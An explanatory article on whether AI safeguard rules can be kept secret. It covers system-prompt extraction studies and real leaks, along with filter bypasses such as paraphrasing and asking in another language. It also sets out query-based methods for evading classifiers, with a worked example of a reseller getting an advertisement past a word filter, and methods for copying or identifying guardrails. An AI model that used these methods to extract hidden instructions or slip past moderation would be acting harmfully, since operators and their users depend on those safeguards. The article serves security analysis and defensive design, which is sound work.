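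Operators also have fewer ways to recover from a leak than from a stolen password. A user can replace a password with an unrelated one and be as safe as before. Larder can rewrite its file, but it has to keep "marzipan" on the list as long as its moderators want to block the word.

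## Can rules written into a system prompt stay secret?

Rules in a system prompt are hard to keep secret because the model that applies them also writes the replies, and it can include the rules in a reply. This can happen even though the prompt is stored on the operator's server, like a blocklist that isn't shipped with an app.

### A secret in the model's input

No message can make Larder's keyword filter print its blocklist, because nothing in the filter's code copies an entry into the response.

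A language model has no such barrier, because it generates its reply from the system prompt and the member's message together. Language models are good at repeating, summarising and translating their input, and can do so with the instruction about Copperpan as easily as with a question about marzipan. A single reply can reproduce a prompt of several hundred words.

Larder could add an instruction not to reveal the prompt. The model would usually follow it, but not always, because it is just another instruction in the same prompt.

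Parts of a prompt can even appear when nobody asks for them. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a sample exchange in the prompt that Anthropic published for its model Claude Fable 5.1. A parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the assistant offers a skateboarding axolotl instead to avoid copying a famous character. Willison sent the parent's request to the model and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl.

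### How often extraction works

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested prompt extraction on 11 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. They used prompts from three collections as the secrets, so they could check each result against the original. For most models they sent 105 queries per prompt and kept the most credible result. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

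They counted a guess as exact if it contained every sentence of the prompt word for word. For an approximate match, they required

$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p,g)|}{|p|} \ge 0.9$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of the prompt in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LCS is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the guess, with gaps allowed. For GPT-4, 63.3 percent of guesses were exact matches and 86.0 percent were approximate matches. The other models averaged between 42.5 and 74.1 percent for exact matches and between 67.9 and 95.2 percent for approximate ones.

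Llama 2's chat models and GPT-4 use special markers to separate the system prompt from the user's text, but they still revealed most of their prompts.

The test was easier than many real cases because the models had no instructions to keep the prompt secret and many of the prompts were short. An approximate match can also omit the one rule that matters, since a guess at a 2,300-word prompt could leave out about 230 words and still count as a match.

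Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested four models that were among the most capable available in January 2026. They gave each model a known prompt and had a program question it. Another model then converted the real prompt and the recovered text into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, that represent their meaning. The team measured the similarity of the two lists:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

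Texts with the same meaning score close to 1. The team repeated the test, first with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt and then with a long one that described known extraction methods and how to respond to them.

| Model | No protection | Simple instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
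| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction lowered the average score by 6 percent and didn't help Claude at all. The detailed one lowered it by 18 percent.

It is hard to say how much of a prompt a score of 0.587 represents, but it doesn't mean that 58.7 percent of the rules were recovered. Two prompts about the same subject could score well even if one forbade what the other allowed, so the measure is more useful for showing that a defence made a difference than for showing what an evader learned. The scores also can't be compared directly with the 2023 match rates.

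Sophisticated questioning added fairly little in at least one case. On Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, plain requests scored about 0.80, and the full program scored 0.89 after ten attempts.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A language model can make up a convincing system prompt when it doesn't have one, so anyone trying to extract a prompt needs some way to check whether the output is real.

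The usual check is to repeat the extraction in separate conversations, so that the model can't copy its own earlier answer. Details that the model makes up tend to vary, while text it copies from its input stays the same. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model on 16,000 extractions to estimate, from how well the attempts agreed, how much of the real prompt each one contained. When its confidence was at least 90 percent, it was right more than 90 percent of the time for every model they reported except Alpaca-7B, where it was right 80 percent of the time.

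Zheng and colleagues used agreement as their measure of success on 41 commercial models whose prompts they didn't know. All 41 passed, and the paper's abstract describes this as "full or near-complete system prompt recovery", but only Grok produced actual prompt text. The team classed 29 percent of the results as detailed descriptions of rules, and 68 percent as little more than the model's identity and general guidelines, such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

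A model could consistently produce guidelines like these from its training, even without a hidden prompt. That may have happened here, because the team used an API, a connection for software developers, instead of the companies' own chat apps. Anthropic, for one, says updates to its apps' prompts don't apply to its API.

The study also contains good evidence that a model can be consistently wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one on repeated attempts. Agreement correlated strongly with accuracy (0.94), but every model in those tests had a real prompt to reveal, so the result doesn't establish what agreement means when there may be no prompt.

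If several people extract the same prompt, it is less likely to be a forgery or a quirk of one account. The model could still be giving everyone the same false answer. People may also be repeating text that is already online, and a model that can search the web may do the same. In July 2025 a user got what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, but Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search.

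A stronger test is to ask the model for a detail it could hardly produce without the hidden text. Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* includes an example from August 2025. When he used GPT-5 through the API, it could give the day's date although he hadn't supplied it, so it was evidently receiving some hidden text. Another user had posted what he said was that text, which set the length of answers to 3 on a scale of 1 to 10 and used an odd technical term for the setting. Willison couldn't extract the text himself, but when he asked GPT-5 about the term without mentioning a number, it answered that its current setting was about 3 out of 10. He concluded that the leaked text was probably accurate.

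The best way to check an extracted prompt is to compare it with a published copy, though even that can be out of date. Zhang and colleagues extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and compared it with a version that an Anthropic employee had posted earlier that month. The extracted prompt mostly matched, but it lacked three sentences and had an extra one. Extractions in several languages had the same differences, so the team thought Anthropic might have edited the prompt in the meantime.

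### From Sydney to goblins

The best-known early leak came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Rickard, who collected leaked prompts on his blog that year, reproduces rules that include the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. The same collection includes the prompt for GitHub Copilot Chat, whose rules are labelled "confidential and permanent".

Most of Bing's rules were mundane, such as a limit of three web searches per turn.

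In mid-2024, ChatGPT accidentally revealed its instructions to a Reddit user who had only typed a greeting, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just (accidentally) shared all of its secret rules*. The rules included a limit of one image per request and an instruction to consult three to ten web pages when searching. TechRadar's reporter found that the greeting no longer worked but that asking directly still did. BGR's *Someone got ChatGPT to reveal its secret instructions from OpenAI* describes a reporter trying both the greeting and the direct request and getting only a tidied-up summary, along with his own saved preferences. OpenAI may have changed something between the two tests, or the model may have answered differently.

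The leak also shows that a chatbot can mix its real instructions with invented details. Users learned that ChatGPT had a personality called "v2", and the chatbot also described a v3 and a v4. It told BGR's reporter that the other personalities were hypothetical.

Some users then got several images at once by telling ChatGPT to ignore the one-image rule. Knowing the rule probably saved them little effort, since anyone who asked for four images and received one could have guessed it. OpenAI could have enforced the limit more reliably in the software that ran the image generator, where users couldn't override it through chat.

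By 2026 leaked prompts were far longer. In May the Washington Post published Kevin Schaul's *See the hidden rules behind AI. Then use them to rewrite this article* (title as given in RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI*, 2026). It drew on prompts collected by Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist who had gotten popular chatbots to reveal their instructions. The prompts ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, according to the Greek news site in.gr's report on the article. Most of the rules concerned personality or company policy. ChatGPT's rules, for example, banned stock phrases such as "If you want".

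Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had a strange rule against mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The rule wasn't much of a secret. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that it was in a file OpenAI itself had posted on GitHub. OpenAI then explained the rule in public. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026), training for a "Nerdy" personality had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to the model's other behaviour.

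That file confirms one rule in the collection, but the rest need to be checked separately. *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model’s Responses*, the French telecoms company Orange's analysis of a leaked set of prompts on GitHub, cautions that nobody had clearly documented how the set was extracted. It adds that a prompt's text doesn't show how much the prompt influences the model's answers.

### Who publishes, and what they leave out

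Anthropic began posting the prompts for its Claude chat apps in August 2024 (Willison 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). As of late 2026, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions.

Willison found rules missing from the published prompt when Claude Fable 5.1 described in detail when it could end an abusive conversation. The model said these rules came from separate blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own input isn't proof, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions of the prompt exist. Willison also says Anthropic publishes no system prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork.

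Elon Musk's company xAI took a similar position on its chatbot, Grok. One of its engineers, Igor Babuschkin, wrote in a post he later deleted that xAI didn't protect its prompts because users should be able to see what Grok is asked to do. After an incident in May 2025, xAI put prompts on GitHub and promised regular updates, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

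That July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this instruction had never appeared in the published versions of the prompt, so anyone relying on them to learn Grok's rules would have missed it.

The GitHub collection seems to have fallen behind since then. A copy of SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org* from the end of May 2026 still described it as actively updated, although the site's own data showed that the last change was six months earlier. In July, xAI released the full code of Grok Build, a programming tool separate from the chatbot (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*).

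Other companies publish less. In its July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about system prompts for OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's most advanced systems. Meta and DeepSeek let others download their models and run them with any prompt, but neither disclosed the prompts for its own hosted service. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat systems.

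Companies don't always try hard to protect the prompts they leave unpublished. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison got the same instructions from several requests and remarked that the company mostly didn't seem to try to prevent this. He was less happy about GPT-5's hidden API prompt, because developers building on a model need to know what other instructions it receives.

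### Blocking the prompt's text

An operator can also check each reply before the user sees it and block any that contains part of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned nothing if a reply shared five consecutive tokens with the prompt. It reduced the success of their original method to zero on all three models they tried.

They then had the models disguise their output in ways that the team could reverse. Alpaca-7B followed these instructions too poorly, so the filter still stopped almost everything. The team recovered an average of 35 percent of prompts from a larger model, Vicuna-33B, and 72 percent from Llama-2-chat-70B. Three models from different families are too few to establish a trend, but it makes sense that a filter would protect a model less well if the model is good at following complicated instructions.

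Microsoft's Bing chatbot probably had a similar filter. A request in English failed, but the chatbot revealed its prompt in Japanese, even though the prompt told it to refuse to discuss its instructions.

A plain paraphrase gets past this kind of filter. Suppose Larder's prompt contains the sentence "Do not discuss the rival recipe site Copperpan with members." If the assistant replies, "I can't talk about Copperpan because it competes with us," the reply has no five consecutive words in common with that sentence, so the filter lets it through and the member learns the rule. The filter protects the prompt's wording, which matters to a company that sells or reuses its prompts, but someone trying to evade the rules needs only their meaning.

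Larder could use a second model to judge whether a reply reveals an instruction in any form. This might catch many paraphrases, but it would also block honest answers. If a member asks why the assistant won't compare Larder with Copperpan, any truthful explanation discloses the rule. The second model would also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues considered a classifier that screens users' queries instead, and expected that an attacker with enough resources could probably get past it.

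ProxyPrompt, a defence that Zheng and colleagues describe, rewrites the prompt so that it still works but no longer shows the original wording. Even if the rewriting is perfect, the assistant still declines to discuss Copperpan, so a member who asks about five recipe sites and gets answers about four can work out the rule without seeing the prompt.

### What belongs in a prompt

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* explains that the leak itself is usually not the real problem. If a leaked prompt contains a database password, for example, the mistake was putting the password there. OWASP also expects attackers to work out many of a prompt's restrictions just by using the application.

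One of OWASP's examples is a bank whose chatbot prompt mentions a $5,000 daily transaction limit. OWASP warns that an attacker who learns the limit could exceed it, but that can happen only if the bank's payment system doesn't check the limit itself, in which case a customer could also exceed it by accident. OWASP recommends enforcing such controls in separate software that is predictable and auditable.

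OWASP goes further and recommends against using prompts to control a model's behaviour where possible. The companies behind prompts of up to 27,000 words evidently don't follow this advice, and some rules have no obvious alternative to a prompt. For example, it would be hard to write ordinary code that makes an assistant concise or polite.

An operator can safely put a rule in a prompt if it could accept both the rule being published and the model occasionally failing to follow it. Instructions about tone and length and the rule about goblins meet this standard. Larder's instruction about Copperpan probably does too, since the worst likely result is some teasing from members. WhatsApp's instruction not to recommend a regulator doesn't meet it, because its publication was embarrassing even though it gave nobody a way around a safeguard.

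Larder shouldn't put discount codes in the prompt if only some members may use them. The codes should stay in a database until other software has checked that the member qualifies. Likewise, Larder should use access controls on the server, not just an instruction in the prompt, to keep one member's private messages from being shown to another.

The forty-word blocklist also belongs in the ordinary filter, where a prober has to guess each word. If Larder moved the list into the prompt, one reply could reveal all forty words, and the model would probably enforce the list less reliably than the filter does.

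## Can a learned classifier be reconstructed, and does an evader need to?

A prober can train a model that imitates a learned classifier on most messages, but the copy will be wrong on some, and the prober won't know which. An evader often doesn't need a copy. Researchers have proved that, for simple classifiers, an evader needs only a limited number of queries to find a passing message close to the best one available. No such proof covers the language models that now do much of this filtering.

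### What there is to recover

Larder's classifier has a decision boundary rather than a written condition that a prober could find. The boundary separates messages that score below 0.80 from those that score 0.80 or more, and each query shows which side one message is on. A prober who changes a blocked message one word at a time until it passes has found the boundary at one place, but has learned little about where it runs elsewhere.

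A prober can collect messages along with the filter's decisions and train a surrogate model on them. The prober can then test any message on the surrogate in private, but gets only a prediction of the filter's decision, not a rule that can be quoted.

### The cheapest message that passes

Lowd and Meek called their problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, although their adversary doesn't have to reconstruct the classifier. The adversary succeeds by finding a passing message whose cost is within a fixed factor of the minimum. The number of membership queries must also stay polynomial in the number of features, which are the things the classifier measures, such as whether a word is present. Cost depends on how far the message is from the ideal one, $x^a$:

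$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

Here $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. By this standard, a surrogate that classifies 99 percent of ordinary mail correctly is useless if it misclassifies the one message the spammer wants to send.

A linear classifier compares a weighted total of a message's features with a threshold. If the features can take any value, the adversary can evade the classifier at the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Suppose a message is 12 points over the threshold. Removing a percentage point of capital letters lowers the score by 3 at a cost of 1, while removing a percentage point of link text lowers it by 4 at a cost of 2. The total cost is 4 if the adversary changes only the capitals and 6 if it changes only the links, and any mixture falls in between.

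The adversary can estimate the weights by starting just below the threshold and measuring how far each feature must move to flip the decision. A feature with twice the weight flips it in half the distance. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets the cost within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum, for any $\varepsilon$ the adversary chooses. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so greater precision takes few extra queries.

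Words are harder, because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Here the guarantee is only the factor of 2 mentioned earlier, and it requires every change to be weighted equally. The search starts from a message that passes and works back towards the ideal one. It undoes any unnecessary change, then tries to replace two changes with one.

### A small example

Suppose Larder switches to a linear filter that adds up points for the words in a message and blocks any message that scores more than 10. A reseller wants to post "Bulk vanilla bargain, order today". Those words score 4, 5, 5, 4 and 2, a total of 20, and every other word scores zero. The reseller knows none of this, but knows that "My oven burnt the cake" passes.

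Turning the advertisement into the oven message takes ten changes, removing five words and adding five others. The reseller starts from the oven message and tries to undo these changes one at a time. Adding "vanilla" brings the score to 5 and then adding "bargain" brings it to 10, so both versions pass. Adding "bulk", "order" or "today" as well takes the score over 10, so the filter blocks all three attempts. The reseller then deletes the five oven words one by one, and every version passes. The final message is "vanilla bargain", which is three changes from the advertisement.

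The reseller then tries swaps, putting back two of the three missing words and dropping either "vanilla" or "bargain" instead. All six combinations score between 11 and 13, so the filter blocks them. The search has taken 16 queries, nine of them blocked.

The true minimum is two changes, because "bulk order today" scores exactly 10. The search therefore ended at 1.5 times the minimum, within the guarantee. But the reseller would surely rather post "vanilla bargain", which at least names the product. The guarantee is based only on the number of changes, with every word valued equally, but some words matter more than others in an advertisement.

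The reseller also can't rule out that some innocent word lowers the score. Trying 1,000 other words as replacements for each of the three pairs would take another 3,000 queries.

### The spam experiment

This is why Lowd and Meek's test on realistic filters took so many queries. They trained two linear spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated adversary could mostly change only words from one of three lists. These are the medians from 1,000 runs for each combination, leaving out runs that failed at the start:

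| Filter and word list | Words changed | Cost relative to minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
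| Maximum entropy, 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

The worst result in any completed run was 1.5 times the minimum, within the guaranteed factor of 2. Using a short word list cut the median number of queries by about 90% and added only a few changes to the message. At $0.40 per thousand calls, 9,000 queries would cost $3.60 and 261,000 would cost about $104.

These figures look somewhat better than they should because they exclude the runs in which the adversary never found a word that affected the decision. That happened in 16.3 percent of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6 percent of the maximum entropy runs. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could probably get past this by also changing the subject line or starting from different messages. The worst run took almost 6.5 million queries, but they had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer with some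 knowledge of the subject could use far fewer.

### Evasion without reconstruction

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these guarantees to filters with curved boundaries, provided that either the blocked messages or the passing ones form a convex set. A set is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. This includes linear filters and some anomaly detectors, such as one that passes everything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

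If a filter's blocked set is convex, a prober can search for the smallest change that gets a message through. The prober picks a limit on the total change and tests the messages that use all of it on a single feature, moving that feature either up or down. With $D$ features, there are $2D$ such messages. If the filter blocks them all, it must also block every other message within the limit, because those messages lie between the ones tested. If any tested message passes, the prober has found a change within the limit that works. Either result narrows the range in which the smallest change can lie, and the prober tries a new limit inside that range.

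Let $C^-$ be the cost of a message known to pass, and $C^+$ a cost below which the filter is known to block everything. The number of rounds needed to get within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum is

$$L=\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log (C^-/C^+)}{\log(1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

If $C^-$ is 1,000 times $C^+$ and the prober wants to be within 10 percent, seven rounds are enough. With 100 features, that is at most 1,400 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version and prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better.

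When the probing ends, the evader has one good message and still doesn't know where most of the boundary is. Reconstructing a convex boundary is hard in general, but the evader only needs a message that would pass under every boundary that could be the real one. Proving that outsiders can't reconstruct a filter therefore doesn't show that it is hard to evade.

A polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. If the passing set is the convex one, the method needs on the order of $D^5$ queries for $D$ features, ignoring constants and slower-growing terms. With 100 features, that is ten billion queries, which would take more than 300 years at one per second.

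### How far language models depart from the theory

*CorrectGuard* (2026) tests three guardrails, which are models that screen what goes into or comes out of an AI system. They have 2, 8 and 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so even the smallest has roughly 7,000 times as many as the Hotmail filters. The theory's query limits depend on the number of input features, so size alone wouldn't invalidate them. The shape of the boundary is a bigger problem for the theory.

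A word pushes a linear filter's score in the same direction in every message, but its effect on a language model's score depends on the words around it. For example, "code" might raise the score of a message about vouchers and have no effect on the score of a question about the dress code for a baking course. With a language model, there is therefore no reason to expect either the blocked or the passing messages to form a convex set.

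The evader also has to write text, whereas the proofs let the adversary choose any combination of feature values. A language model turns text into thousands of internal numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces the combination the evader wants. Nelson and colleagues listed this among the practical obstacles to their method, along with noisy answers and features the adversary doesn't know about. They also assumed that the filter stays the same during the search, but a real operator can retrain it.

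Even the result of a membership query has become harder to interpret. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) reports that security testers often struggle to tell whether a guardrail blocked a request or the language model behind it refused. A prober who gets a refusal may therefore be learning about the model instead of the guardrail.

These differences remove the guarantee, but they don't make evasion hard. No one can guarantee that an evader will find a way to get a message through while losing little of its value within a set number of queries, or that no such message exists. The usual measure of that loss also fits poorly, because a paraphrase can change every word in a message and keep almost all of its meaning.

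### How good is a copy?

Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of test messages on which it agrees with the target. For a surrogate $s$, a target $t$ and a test set $X$,

$$\text{fidelity}(s)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}[s(x)=t(x)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. The result depends heavily on the test set. If Larder blocks one ordinary message in 100, a surrogate that passes everything has a fidelity of 99 percent.

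How closely a copy matches the original also depends on the task. In *ADS-C* (2026), a study of image classifiers, copies agreed with the original 83 percent of the time with ten categories and 49 percent with 100. A defence that distorted the original's answers without changing its first choice cut these figures to 52 and 31 percent. This defence wouldn't help a filter that gives only a yes or no, because there is nothing to distort except the decision.

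Even when a copy has high fidelity, meaning that it agrees with the original on most messages, its labels for individual messages can be quite uncertain. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied a language model that labelled the sentiment of financial news. The copies agreed with the original on 92 to 94 percent of the test items. They then made 500 slightly altered versions of each copy by randomly switching off a few of its internal connections. At the mildest setting, there were about 15 percent of items on which at least one version disagreed with the copy. At a somewhat stronger setting this rose to 32 percent, although fidelity had barely changed.

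That measure makes disagreement look more widespread than it is, because a case counts even if only one version in 500 disagrees. In a similar test on chest X-rays, at least one version disagreed with the copy on as many as 74 percent of the images, but no single version disagreed on more than about 4 percent. The altered versions were also variations on one copy, and the task wasn't safety filtering. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a copy's answer about any particular message.

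An evader can use even an unreliable copy of a filter, by trying the messages that the copy passes against the real one. Suppose a reseller has 1,000 rewordings of an advertisement, of which Larder would pass 50 and block 950, and a copy of Larder that classifies 93 percent of each group correctly. The copy passes about 46 of the 50 and about 67 of the 950. A rewording that the copy passes therefore has about a 41 percent chance of getting through Larder, compared with 5 percent for one chosen at random, so the reseller needs two or three live attempts on average instead of about 20.

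That saves roughly 18 queries per message. If training the surrogate took 10,000 queries, the evader would need about 570 messages to save that many, so copying a filter makes sense for a bulk spammer but hardly at all for someone with one thing to post. The 93 percent figure may also be too high, because the evader searches for messages that the surrogate passes, and that search will tend to find the surrogate's mistakes.

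### The $85 guardrail copy

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) claims to have copied the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on feedback from each system. It reports a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in API charges. The paper was under review when it was released.

The rule matching rate comes from a multiple-choice test about values, covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics, so it doesn't measure whether the surrogate recovered any filter rules. Two models might agree on most of these questions even if neither was trained on the other's outputs, because developers train many chat models towards similar views. The score would be more informative if compared with the same model's score before training, but the reported results for this test cover only the trained surrogates.

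Another measure is closer to what a guardrail does. Yao and colleagues gave the original systems and the surrogates two sets of hostile prompts. The jailbreak set tries to talk a model out of its safeguards, and the injection set tries to override its instructions. A separate model, LlamaGuard, then scored the toxicity of the replies, with lower scores being safer:

| System copied | Jailbreak set, original | Jailbreak set, surrogate | Injection set, original | Injection set, surrogate |
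|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On the jailbreak set, where lower scores are better, the copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT itself. It still beat the rival copying methods, which scored from 0.254 to a little over 0.30. If the untrained model also scored about 0.30, training closed only around a third of the gap with ChatGPT.

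The injection results are much closer, and the choice of judge matters. When GPT-4o scored the replies, the surrogate of ChatGPT got 0.470 on the injection set and ChatGPT got 0.528, so the copy was apparently safer than the original. A surrogate that refuses more than its target isn't a faithful copy either. Even identical scores wouldn't show that the copy is faithful, because two systems can be equally toxic overall but fail on different prompts.

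Yao and colleagues also tested whether the surrogates could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The surrogates were 84 to 90 percent accurate and missed 15 to 27 percent of the harmful prompts. Their answers appear to have been scored against the datasets' own labels, not the copied systems' decisions. If so, the results show that the surrogates are fairly good filters, but not how closely they match the systems they copied.

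So the surrogates picked up a general tendency to refuse hostile prompts, and their answers about values mostly matched those of the original systems. The published measures don't show that the surrogates reproduced any written rule, any threshold or the originals' decisions on individual prompts. Because the feedback came from complete chat systems, a surrogate could have learned the caution trained into the chat model and nothing about a separate guardrail.

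When a model is copied, its refusals may be particularly easy to lose. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a surrogate trained on the output of a medical model, Meditron-7B. The two models received different safety verdicts on 10 of 50 hostile prompts, mostly because the surrogate gave an unsafe answer where Meditron had refused. With so few prompts, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent.

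### Recognising a guardrail instead of copying it

Developers often use a guardrail that anyone can download. An evader who works out which one an application uses can download it instead of building a surrogate.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, tested whether outsiders could identify an application's guardrail from its refusals. On each of two language models, they built one test application without a guardrail and ten with different guardrails, then tried to detect four well-known open guardrails. They identified all four without error, whether the guardrail screened the user's input or the model's output. Adding a second guardrail caused no errors either.

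The test also recognised modified versions. It counted any score above 0.5 as a match, and two guardrails that other developers had built from LlamaGuard scored 1.00 and 0.81 in the test for LlamaGuard. Some results were less clear-cut, such as the score of 0.44, just below the cut-off, for an application that used LlamaGuard3 in the output test for LlamaGuard2.

Yang and colleagues built all the applications themselves. They didn't test written rules or chat models instructed to act as filters, and they say a fully proprietary guardrail is harder to identify. The finding therefore matters most to developers who use a popular open guardrail unchanged. LlamaGuard3, one such guardrail, was downloaded more than 335,000 times in March 2025.

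For those developers, identification has much the same effect as a leaked file, because the evader can then run the guardrail on their own computer as often as they like and inspect how it works. If the developer has trained it further, the public version is only an approximation, though possibly a better one than a surrogate trained from scratch.

### What a prober ends up with

| Type of rule | What the prober has after a successful attempt | What remains unknown |
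|---|---|---|
| Keyword | The exact word or combination | The other entries on the list |
| Regular expression | An automaton that gives the same answers on everything tested | Rare branches, and how the author wrote the pattern |
| Learned classifier | A surrogate that predicts decisions, or just one message that passes | Which of the surrogate's predictions are wrong |
| Open guardrail, identified | The model itself | Any changes the developer made, and the settings |

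These differences matter more to auditors than to evaders, who need only one message that passes. A journalist who has recovered a keyword can print it, and a reader can check it with one query. A surrogate supports only statistical claims, for example that a filter tends to block messages that mention a particular group. The auditor still has to confirm those claims on the real filter.

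## Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply to safeguard rules?

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to safeguard rules in that an operator shouldn't rely on a filter that stops working once people know its rules. The principle doesn't settle whether to publish those rules. The comparison with ciphers also has an important limit, because most filters contain nothing that does the job of a secret key.

### A cipher the enemy may steal

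In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs complained that French scholars were recommending military ciphers that an experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He set out six requirements for a better system. The famous one is that the system must not need secrecy, so that an army can lose it to the enemy without harm. Another is that correspondents must be able to remember their key, a short shared secret, without written notes and change it whenever they like.

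Kerckhoffs objected to secret tables, machines and dictionaries, but not to secret keys. The French army was then using a code dictionary, a book listing numbers that stand for words and phrases. The more people held a copy, the more likely the enemy was to capture one in battle, and Kerckhoffs thought this was reason enough to condemn the dictionary.

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that the enemy knows the system. He did this partly to keep the mathematics manageable. He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because users of a secret system must expect the enemy to work it out eventually.

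Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), applied the idea to computers and called it "open design". They argued that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Levchenko's slides for a computer security course, *CSE 127* (2017), reproduce the page that gives their reasons. Many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check it before relying on it. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret, and the blocklist that GitHub shipped with Copilot did not stay secret.

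Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design. An army can keep its cipher machine locked in a safe and still satisfy the principle, provided its messages would stay secure if somebody stole the machine. Kerckhoffs also wanted military schools to teach the method openly, but for a separate reason. He thought officers who had studied codebreaking would make fewer mistakes that reveal keys.

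If Larder's rules leaked, the voucher pattern would still force spammers to disguise their codes, but the rule on "marzipan" would stop almost nobody who wanted to evade it.

### Is a blocklist a key?

An operator might answer that the blocklist is the key, so everyone may know that Larder compares messages with a list as long as the list itself stays secret. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, draws a general lesson that helps to judge this answer. Any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have as few secrets as possible, and they should be easy to replace.

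| | Cipher key | Blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| How the operator chooses it | At random | By picking words that people are likely to type |
| What a wrong guess reveals | That one key, out of an enormous number, is wrong | That one word is not on the list |
| What ordinary use reveals | Practically nothing, if the cipher is sound | One answer for every message |
| How the operator replaces it | By generating another number | By finding other words that block the same messages, if there are any |

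Size isn't the problem. Shannon pointed out that a codebreaker who doesn't know which type of cipher the enemy chose can treat that choice as part of the key. Larder's blocklist can be treated in the same way. If every set of forty words from a ten-million-word dictionary were equally likely, the uncertainty about the list would be

$$\log_2 \binom{10{,}000{,}000}{40} \approx 771$$

bits, about six times as much as for a 128-bit key.

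However, a prober can learn the list one word at a time. With a good cipher, a guess that gets 127 of the 128 bits right produces the same gibberish as any other wrong guess, so an attacker has to find the whole key at once, among about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities. A prober who tests "marzipan" learns whether it is blocked, whatever the other 39 entries are, and ten million queries would cover the whole dictionary. Moderators also choose words that people really use, so a prober who starts with likely words will find most of the list much sooner.

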